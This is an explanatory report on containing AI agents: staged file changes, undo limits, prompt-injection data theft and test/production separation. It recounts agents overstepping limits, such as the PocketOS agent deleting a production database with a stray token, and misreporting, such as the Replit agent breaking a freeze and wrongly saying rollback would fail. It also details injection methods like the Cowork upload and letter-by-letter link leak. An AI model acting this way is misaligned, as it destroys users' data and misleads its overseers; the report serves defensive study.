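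Some harnesses keep their own history. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts and keeps file versions for the last 100. Anthropic warns that this doesn't replace version control. The checkpoints cover only changes made with the harness's file-editing tools, so rewinding won't restore a file the agent deleted with `rm`. They also miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, and a restore skips linked files. By default, Claude Code deletes the saved versions about 30 days after the session last saved one, which may be too early for a firm that finds the damage when it prepares its quarterly accounts. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, a companion page to the study of 290 reports, lists 22 reports in which a harness's undo feature missed changes made from the command line.

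### How staged changes work

A staged change is one that software holds apart from the real files until a person accepts or discards it. The real files stay unchanged while the agent works, so nobody has to remember to save a version first.

The software keeps a separate layer that records what the agent has done. When the agent writes to a file, the software puts a copy in the layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the layer gets an entry marking that path as empty. When the agent reads a file, the software looks in the layer first and then in the real folder. Let $B(p)$ be what the real folder holds at path $p$, and let $L(p)$ be the layer's entry for that path. The agent then sees:

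$$
V(p) =
\begin{cases}
L(p) & \text{if the layer has an entry for } p\\
B(p) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

This merged view lets the agent build on its own work. If the agent corrects a spreadsheet and then runs a script on it, the script reads the corrected version. When the agent finishes, the software compares $V$ with $B$ and lists the differences. Accepting the changes makes the real folder match $V$, and discarding them empties the layer.

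Suppose the agent adds a row to `suppliers.xlsx`, deletes `inv-118.pdf` as a duplicate, and renames `scan-07.pdf` to `acme-march.pdf`. Before the bookkeeper decides, the files look like this:

| Path | Real folder | Entry in the layer | Agent's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| `suppliers.xlsx` | Old spreadsheet | New spreadsheet | New spreadsheet |
| `inv-118.pdf` | Invoice | Empty | No file |
| `scan-07.pdf` | Scan | Empty | No file |
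| `acme-march.pdf` | No file | Pointer to the real `scan-07.pdf` | Scan |

The bookkeeper gets a list of one modified file, one deleted file and one renamed file. The list shows only the net change, so a temporary file that the agent created and then deleted doesn't appear. The bookkeeper can open `inv-118.pdf` in the real folder and compare it with the invoice it supposedly duplicates. If it isn't a duplicate, the bookkeeper discards the changes and loses only the agent's work. Otherwise, accepting the changes updates the spreadsheet, deletes the duplicate and renames the scan.

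For office files, a list of file names isn't enough, because a modified spreadsheet might contain one new row or a different bank account number for every supplier. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a design for agents that do office work, shows spreadsheet changes by row and cell and presentation changes by slide, though the bookkeeper still has to read them carefully.

### YoloFS

YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system, stages changes across the whole disk, including files outside the project, files that Git ignores, and the `.git` folder. Only the user can commit or discard the changes.

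Renaming is a problem for many staging systems. OverlayFS, a layered file system included in Linux, normally copies a whole file into its layer when the agent renames it, even if the contents haven't changed. YoloFS stores a pointer instead, as in the last row of the table. This makes renaming quick but complicates committing. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, moving either one into place would overwrite the other, so YoloFS first moves them to temporary names.

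Staging alone gives the user one combined result for a session that may have run hundreds of commands. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

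Staging can't reverse a read, because reading a file changes nothing on the disk. YoloFS therefore also lets the user give a path one of five permissions: allow, deny, read-only, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. Each permission applies to everything below that path unless the user sets a more specific one. If the user takes too long to answer a question, YoloFS refuses access.

In a speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit over 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. However, YoloFS works only on Linux and runs inside the kernel, so a firm would have to add experimental code to the most sensitive part of the operating system.

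### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a cleaning script also deleted the project's introductory notes, and a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. In some tasks the agent could read the harmful script, while in others the harmful code was in a program whose source code was unavailable.

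They tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 both times. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it took the program apart and asked the user before running it. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, with the same model, also allowed the damage in 10 tasks and asked in one. Gemini CLI, with Gemini 3 Flash, allowed it in nine and didn't manage to run the command in the other two. Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, asked to run the command outside its sandbox in all 11. Its request included the command but didn't mention the hidden damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

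With YoloFS, Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks without being prompted to look for it. In one of these tasks, a formatting tool rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. Claude returned to the earlier snapshot, read the script and concluded that it was destructive.

In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took for a normal step in preparing a release. Another replaced a project's settings with defaults, and Claude judged the new settings safe. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 tasks as "caught", but that assumes a user would have rejected the changes that Claude accepted.

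This is a serious limit for office work, because the agent's own mistakes usually look like part of the job. If the agent wrongly decides that 40 invoices are duplicates, the summary will show 40 deleted invoices, as the agent intended. The tests put the fault in a script that the agent ran, so they don't measure how well an agent catches its own bad decisions.

The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small so that agents could inspect everything, which makes the failures without YoloFS more striking. But small projects also make the lists of changes easy to read. In a real project, one command can change thousands of files, and an agent or a person could easily miss a single bad deletion among them. There were also only 11 tasks. Even if they were a random sample of such problems, which they aren't, eight successes would be consistent with a true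 success rate anywhere from 39% to 94%.

### Tests on routine tasks

The other set of tests measured how often agents interrupt the user. It had 112 tasks, each with one operation, such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some files were inside the project, some outside it, and some behind links.

| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
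| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, because it doesn't ask about changes inside the project and usually asks only once about a path outside it. Codex interrupted just as rarely. It first tried each command in its sandbox and asked the user only if the sandbox blocked it, which explains its extra tool calls. On routine work, YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that its questions are easier to answer, because Codex may ask about a command over 300 characters long.

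A program played the user in these tests, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. The tests therefore measured the number of requests, but not whether people would answer them well. They also didn't measure the time a person would spend reviewing the staged changes at the end. Results from single operations are weak evidence of what would happen in a session with hundreds of steps.

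### Staging one command or copying a whole session

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that stages changes without a new file system. A supervising program intercepts a command's requests to change files and sends the changes to a separate layer. When the command finishes, Sandlock can merge the changes into the real files, discard them or keep them for inspection. A "dry run" shows what a command would change without changing the real files.

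Sandlock is easier to install than YoloFS because it doesn't need administrator rights or an addition to the kernel, although it needs a recent version of Linux. It adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, so an agent could use it for every command it runs. But it treats each command or group of linked commands separately, while YoloFS keeps a history of the whole session. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's limits on files, network access and computing resources, and it passed them all. They didn't test whether agents or users catch more mistakes with it.

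Restoring files may not be enough if a program is still running. An accounts program could have the damaged ledger in memory and save it over the restored file. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by copying an entire running container, including its programs, memory and files. An agent can try something risky in one copy and return to another if the attempt fails. The copies share memory and files until one of them makes a change, so they start quickly and take up little extra space.

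Guo and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA tested this on chip-design software. Saving a prepared session to disk and loading it again took 86.5 seconds, while TimeTravelContainer copied it in 1.03 seconds. Six ordinary copies used 25.1 GB of memory at the start, compared with 7.5 GB for six linked ones. The tests replayed fixed workloads without an AI model, so they don't show whether an agent would know when to go back. TimeTravelContainer is designed for trying out alternatives, whereas YoloFS lets a person decide which changes reach the real files.

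An agent also has to know when someone has restored its files to an earlier state. If the conversation isn't restored too, the agent may look for a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both together and adds a short summary of what the agent learned from the failed attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks, agents with this system completed more than agents that continued from the damaged state or started over.

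### When somebody else has changed the files

Undoing an agent's change can destroy a person's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways of undoing an edit to small text files, some of which someone else had edited later. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy always brought back the original contents but erased any later edit. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since. If someone had, the later edit survived, but so did the agent's change. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out.

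Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a small database. An agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but a check against the starting state would have reported success, because the database looked almost exactly as it had before the agent started.

Staged changes can cause similar trouble because the real files may change while the agent's version waits for review. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other systems. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that keeps the version the agent started from and compares it with both the agent's version and the current file. If the two sets of changes affect different lines, the system combines them. If they conflict, it cancels the whole commit before changing any real file and reports the conflicting lines.

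Even changes to different lines can be incompatible. A programmer might rename a function at the top of a file while an agent adds a line further down that uses the old name. *Aegis OS* can test the combined version before the commit to catch errors like this. Bookkeeping has no equally simple test for when a colleague switches a column from pounds to euros and the agent adds new rows in pounds. It is easier to keep other people out of the working folder until the review is over.

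### What undo can't reverse

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for reversing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. Finally, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Renaming an invoice in a private folder meets all three conditions. Deleting a record from an online service may fail the second, if only the service's staff can restore it. An email to a supplier fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if the agent then deletes it from the "sent" folder. Sending a password to a stranger also fails the third. Discarding the staged files won't undo the disclosure, so the firm's only remedy is to change the password.

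Other actions can be compensated for but not truly reversed. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the firm can ask for the money back, but it may have to wait weeks and pay bank charges. If the supplier goes bankrupt before repaying, the firm may get nothing.

Many of the tools that developers connect to agents can take actions like these. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools by how far a user could reverse their effects. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These are draft ratings, prepared with AI help and based on each tool's broadest effect. When one of the two reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of the reviewer's other ratings were more severe, so the draft probably doesn't exaggerate the problem.

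Researchers have put little work into undoing agents' effects. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to reverse an agent's decisions or their effects. Ways to reverse effects on the outside world were rarer still.

AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder and the agent's conversation. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. But it avoids repeating them, because it restores the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again. Rerunning the steps could, for example, send the same payment twice.

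Irreversible actions have to be stopped or held before they happen. YoloFS's path permissions do this for secrets on the disk. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the rest of the agent's work. That could work for a payment order or an email to a supplier, but not when the agent needs the reply to continue, such as when it looks up a supplier's tax number. Those requests would still have to go out before anyone had reviewed them.

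## How harm passes through permitted routes

An agent can leak a firm's files without breaking any rule of its sandbox. An attacker only has to steer it into sending them in a request that the sandbox allows.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running series of notes, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can reach private data, reads material from strangers and has a way to send data out. The invoice agent meets all three conditions if it has network access. Outsiders write the invoices, and the folder holds suppliers' bank details. Removing any one condition stops the plainest attack, but some other attacks need fewer conditions:

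| Attack | If the agent reads nothing from strangers | If nothing valuable is within its reach | If it can't send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on an invoice gets the agent to send the other invoices to a stranger | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A fraudster persuades the bookkeeper to paste in a prompt that sends files out | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Hidden text gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details in the spreadsheet | Fails | Fails | Works |
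| Hidden text gets the agent to put a harmful program in a file that the bookkeeper later opens | Fails | Works | Works |

The last attack works even if the folder is almost empty, because the program runs with the bookkeeper's access instead of the agent's. Anthropic's guidance for Cowork uses a broader test that also covers sabotage. The test is whether the agent can both read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take actions that could harm the user.

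Network access is the easiest thing to remove from the invoice task, because sorting PDFs doesn't need the internet. The firm can't stop the agent from reading invoices, but it can keep payroll and contracts out of the folder and check for credentials left in a settings file.

A company can split invoice processing between two agents. One reads each invoice, with no access to the network or other files, and returns only the supplier, date and amount. The other posts the entries and never sees the invoice. Anthropic describes helper agents that work this way, but warns that the arrangement backfires if the main agent trusts a helper's output more than it would trust the raw text. An instruction can still pass through a free-text field, though not through one that accepts only a number. A false amount or account number would get through even a numbers-only field.

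### The Cowork disclosure

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a theft in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A user connects a folder of confidential property files and adds a document of the kind people share online to teach Claude a task. The document contains instructions that the user can't see. When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, Claude reads the document, follows the hidden instructions and uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The estimate includes financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork doesn't ask the user to approve any of this.

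Claude's code was running in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside address. It had to allow Anthropic's service, because Cowork can't work without it, and that service also accepts file uploads. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file went to that account. A proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, found the destination on the allowlist and let the request through.

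PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records in a separate test. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem.

### What an allowed domain permits

Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a list of places that were safe to contact. After the disclosure, it concluded that each entry grants every function that anyone can reach at that domain. For a request $r$, let $\mathrm{host}(r)$ be its destination and $\mathrm{key}(r)$ the credential it carries. If $D$ is the set of allowed domains, the original rule was:

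$$\text{permit}(r) \iff \mathrm{host}(r) \in D$$

This rule takes no account of who will receive the data. Anthropic's fix adds a condition for requests to its own service, $a$:

$$\text{permit}(r) \iff \mathrm{host}(r) \in D \ \text{ and } \ \big(\mathrm{host}(r) \neq a \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{key}(r) = k_{\text{session}}\big)$$

Here $k_{\text{session}}$ is the token that Cowork issued to that session's virtual machine. The attacker's key doesn't match it, so the proxy rejects the upload. The proxy also blocks a kind of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those that any other customer sends with a valid key.

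Anthropic wrote the faulty proxy itself, while the standard virtual machine software around it did not fail. Anthropic concluded that the parts a company builds itself are often the weakest, which is a reason for a small firm not to write such parts itself.

The fix covers only one domain. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm also allows a file-sharing site because some suppliers post their invoices there. The agent could then upload the whole folder to a stranger's account on that site. Before allowing a site, a firm should find out whether strangers can hold accounts there and whether a proxy can restrict requests to the firm's own account.

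*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. Codex can contact a few expected domains without asking, but it needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't contact Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Its web searches use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages. Codex must use the company's workspace for its own login, but code it writes could probably still send someone else's key to an allowed domain, unless a proxy checks for that too.

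Any code in a sandbox can read a key stored there. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore recommends a credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key to approved requests as they leave. The agent never holds the key but can use the account it unlocks, so the agent can't leak the key. A hijacked agent could still misuse the account through any request the broker approves.

Even a tool that only reads web pages can send data, because its choice of pages can reveal information to the site's owner. Claude's page-reading tool could open addresses that the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, as Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links, one letter per visit. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following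 links on pages it had fetched.

### When the user supplies the instructions

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee pasted in a prompt from an email that looked like a colleague's routine request, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attack needed no hidden text. With so few runs, the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%, and a differently worded prompt might succeed more or less often.

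The defences Anthropic builds into its model depend on what the user asked for. If a user asks for a list of invoices and the agent starts uploading passwords, the mismatch is a warning sign. In the exercise, the user had asked for the upload, so there was no mismatch. A check could block all such requests, but developers often have good reasons to let an agent use a credential or contact an outside service.

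Codex's automatic reviewer may have a similar weakness. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation, and a fraudster could trick the user into giving it.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so even with the sandbox turned on, only its network block would have stopped the upload.

The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When staff shared it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

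### Routes outside the sandbox

Cowork's network limits apply to the code Claude runs. Anthropic warns that they don't cover web search, the page-reading tool, the browser, or add-on tools that use MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Many of these add-ons are connectors, which link the agent to services such as email or a calendar.

Connecting an email account can supply all three conditions for theft. Strangers can write to the inbox, old messages contain private information, and the agent may be able to send mail. A connector that can only read mail removes the third condition. Checking the connector for malicious code doesn't help much, because a sound connector can still deliver a hostile message. The log isn't much use afterwards either, since it shows only an authorised request that succeeded. Anthropic therefore scans tool results before the agent reads them,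 even though this slows the work.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that Cowork can also browse with the user's own Chrome sessions, which gives it access to websites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic blocks banking sites by default, but users have to block healthcare portals, password managers and cloud control panels themselves. The Alliance recommends turning web search off unless a job needs it.

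When Claude controls the screen, it works outside a sandbox and asks for permission before using each application. The screenshots it takes to see what it is doing may capture an open payroll file. Clicking a link in an approved application can open another application that the user never approved.

Add-on tools installed on the user's computer run with the same permissions as any other program there, so a badly written one can delete files outside the working folder even if every command Claude runs stays inside it. Anthropic first ran Cowork's add-ons inside the virtual machine. It moved them out because they were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and because some needed to reach databases on the user's computer.

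A firm can inspect a tool on its own computer and keep using the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it after the firm has approved it. Anthropic therefore recommends testing unfamiliar remote tools on fake data. The firm's network rules may also not cover remote tools. In the set-up OpenAI describes, remote tools connect from OpenAI's service, so an allowlist on the firm's sandbox does not control them.

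A scheduled task can repeat one mistake many times. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that if a prompt injection gets the agent to create a scheduled task, that task can repeat a theft every night until somebody notices.

### Files that carry harm

Opening a folder can be enough to run an attacker's code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings file contains a hook written by an attacker. Claude Code used to read those settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the hook ran immediately. It now reads them only after the developer has answered. The model was not involved in this attack, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have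 prevented it.

Many agents also load standing notes from a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. In Zed's example, a developer asks an agent to review a project change that includes an altered `AGENTS.md` with an instruction to upload a secret key. If an agent can write to its own notes, one successful injection can affect every later session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions. The bookkeeper can put the notes in a read-only folder, but then the agent can't record anything useful in them.

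Strange notes can come from the model itself as well as from attackers. When a conversation grows too long, a harness may have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. OpenAI found that a model in training had added instructions to its own summary that freed it from the usual role of a chatbot. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and said such cases were extremely rare.

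Hidden instructions can also spread from one document to another. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in Word. When someone used a document with hidden instructions as source material for a new one, Copilot could alter the new document and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then pass them on to other documents, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but no fix covered every form of the attack. Instructions could spread the same way in a working folder, where the results of one job often become the material for the next.

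A file made inside the sandbox can also cause harm later, when a program outside the sandbox runs it. Zed lists several examples. An agent could add a build script, which runs with the user's full access when the user next builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Some editors run parts of a project just to analyse its code. A hook in the `.git` folder can run when the user next makes a commit, so Zed's sandbox never lets the agent request write access to that folder.

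An office equivalent is a macro, a small program stored in a spreadsheet. If the agent's table of suppliers contains a macro and the bookkeeper enables it, it runs on a computer that may be logged in to the bank. The bookkeeper can avoid most of this risk by asking for a plain data file and refusing to enable macros.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark that includes attacks from such competitions, and the last two rows of the table below come from that benchmark. The figures for older models come from Anthropic in May 2026 for Opus 4.7, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and The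 Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 |
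| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. On the benchmark used in those rows, attacks succeeded after 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most others.

These figures depend heavily on the attacks. In July 2026, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. The newer results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which is probably the main reason for the increase.

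Attackers succeed far more often when they can practise. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The stronger of the attacker's two versions succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With filters that scan incoming text for injections, the rate fell to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

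Anthropic calls this test deliberately harsh because real attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. That reasoning is fair for an attack on one firm's invoice folder, but anyone can buy a Claude subscription and practise on the same product before sending an invoice.

Fable 5.1 itself resisted every attack in the harsher test. The successful attacks all came from requests that Anthropic's cyber-security filter had passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter was meant to prevent misuse, but it exposed users to a model that is easier to hijack. Customers get the two models together, so the combined figure is the relevant one for them.

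Whether an attack succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and extract its secrets. About 6,000 attempts failed, although 17.8% of single attempts had succeeded against the same model in the screen-control test. Irarrázaval had told the assistant never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, and many participants were probably less skilled than professional testers.

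Screening an agent's actions adds protection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, attempted 720 attacks against recent Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model checks actions before they run. None succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, even for the kinds of attack tested.

Later in August, Rehberger found a different kind of attack that reportedly works 80% of the time. It gets Claude Code to download an archive and run harmless-looking code, which loads a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command. Claude never follows a hidden instruction in this attack, so a prompt injection benchmark might not have included it. Rehberger recommends running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and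 no credentials.

More recently, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to stress such attacks because it sells protection against them, but the result fits the pattern of new attacks succeeding where older ones fail.

### Why a low rate still matters

The risk of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. In Gray Swan's benchmark, five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or about 0.07%. At that rate, a firm that received one hostile invoice a week would have a 3.6% chance of at least one successful attack within a year.

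Independence is a poor assumption for repeated attacks on the same target. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would imply a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded easily on others.

A fraudster can send the same invoice to 10,000 firms at very little cost, and if 0.07% of attempts succeed, an average of seven agents would follow its instructions. Firms often use the same model with similar settings, so one wording may work on hundreds of agents and another on none, even if the average is still seven. A hijacked agent with no network access or connected email can't send the suppliers' bank details to the fraudster, but it can still change them in the table that the bookkeeper is about to use.

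## How test systems are kept apart from production

An agent that works on a test copy of a firm's accounts can't harm the real ones if nothing connects the two. But test and production systems often share something, such as a password file or backup disk, because sharing saves money and set-up time.

### What has to be separate

| If test and production share | An agent working on the test system could |
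|---|---|
| A machine | Delete live files, fill the disk or stop the live program |
| An account with a hosting company | Find the live systems listed beside the test ones and change them |
| A credential | Log in to the live system and do whatever the credential allows |
| Data | Change customers' real records while it appears to edit test ones |
| A network route | Send commands to the live system, or emails and payments to real people |
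| Backups | Destroy the copies that the firm would need after any of these accidents |

Separating only some parts of a test system from production may achieve little. A firm can give its test ledger its own machine and data but still leave the password to the live ledger in a file on that machine. The live ledger is then protected only if the agent can't reach it over the network. Many hosting companies accept commands through an API, an interface that lets programs control a service, and a credential for one of these APIs works from any machine that is online.

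Let $K$ be the set of all credentials the agent can read, and let $P$ be the set of production systems. Each credential $k$ permits a set of actions $A_k$ on a set of systems $X_k$. No credential lets the agent change production if

$$\text{for every } k \in K:\quad X_k \cap P = \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ A_k \subseteq \{\text{read}\}$$

The set $K$ includes credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. The condition assumes that live systems require a credential. Some internal systems instead accept connections from any computer on the office network, so the firm has to block the agent's network route to them.

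### A staging task at PocketOS

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of how an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, PocketOS hosted its systems on Railway, and its developers used the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

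The agent had a routine task in staging, a test environment built to resemble production. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk that Railway provides over the network. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Separating staging from production can't prevent such a decision, but if staging had been a disposable copy under its own account, the agent could have deleted only that copy.

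To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a credential that programs use to send commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Confining the agent to a folder with only the task's files would have kept it from finding the token, as long as it also couldn't read files outside the folder. So would running it on a separate machine with no production credentials.

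PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked on everything in the company's Railway account. A token limited to the staging environment would have failed when the agent tried to use it on a production volume.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds, according to Crane. Blocking the network route from the agent's machine to Railway would have stopped the request, and the deletion would have been reversible if Railway had delayed it.

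Railway tied the backups to the volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. With a daily backup under another account, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of records.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports the main facts. It prints the same request and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* points out that Crane relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the action.

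### When it happened and what came back

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is instead dated 27 April, which is probably when news coverage spread. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, correctly dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April but calls that the day after the incident.

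The OECD entry also refers to "significant data loss". That was true on the Saturday, when PocketOS was running on its old backup and was missing three months of reservations. By Sunday, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The lasting harm was therefore the disruption on Saturday, when customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

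Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" off site in case of fires or hardware failures, and that the customer's ordinary backups only looked unavailable.

Other Railway customers may not be able to recover their data as PocketOS did. Ten days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked for help after three months of live data was overwritten. Railway's support bot replied that the company had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). Either the bot was wrong or Railway doesn't offer its disaster backups to everyone who loses data.

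### Replit's single database

PocketOS had a test environment, but a stray credential connected it to production. Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit. Users of Replit describe what they want and an agent writes the code. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and live use. Lemkin's team hadn't realised this.

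Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, the agent still ran destructive commands and deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation.

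The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune reported that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up, so the person responsible for a database should know how to restore it without the agent's advice.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to a real freeze.

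The current rules in Replit's *Development and production* go further than the first announcement. The agent can't modify the production database. For most apps, it can read live data through a read replica, a separate read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags any database change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval before applying the change.

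An agent can still damage production. Publishing applies changes in the development database's structure to production, so the user may approve a change that deletes data by mistake. If the agent renames a column, for example, Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. The separation also covers only the databases that Replit manages. If a user has stored a password for an outside database among the app's secrets, the agent may be able to use it.

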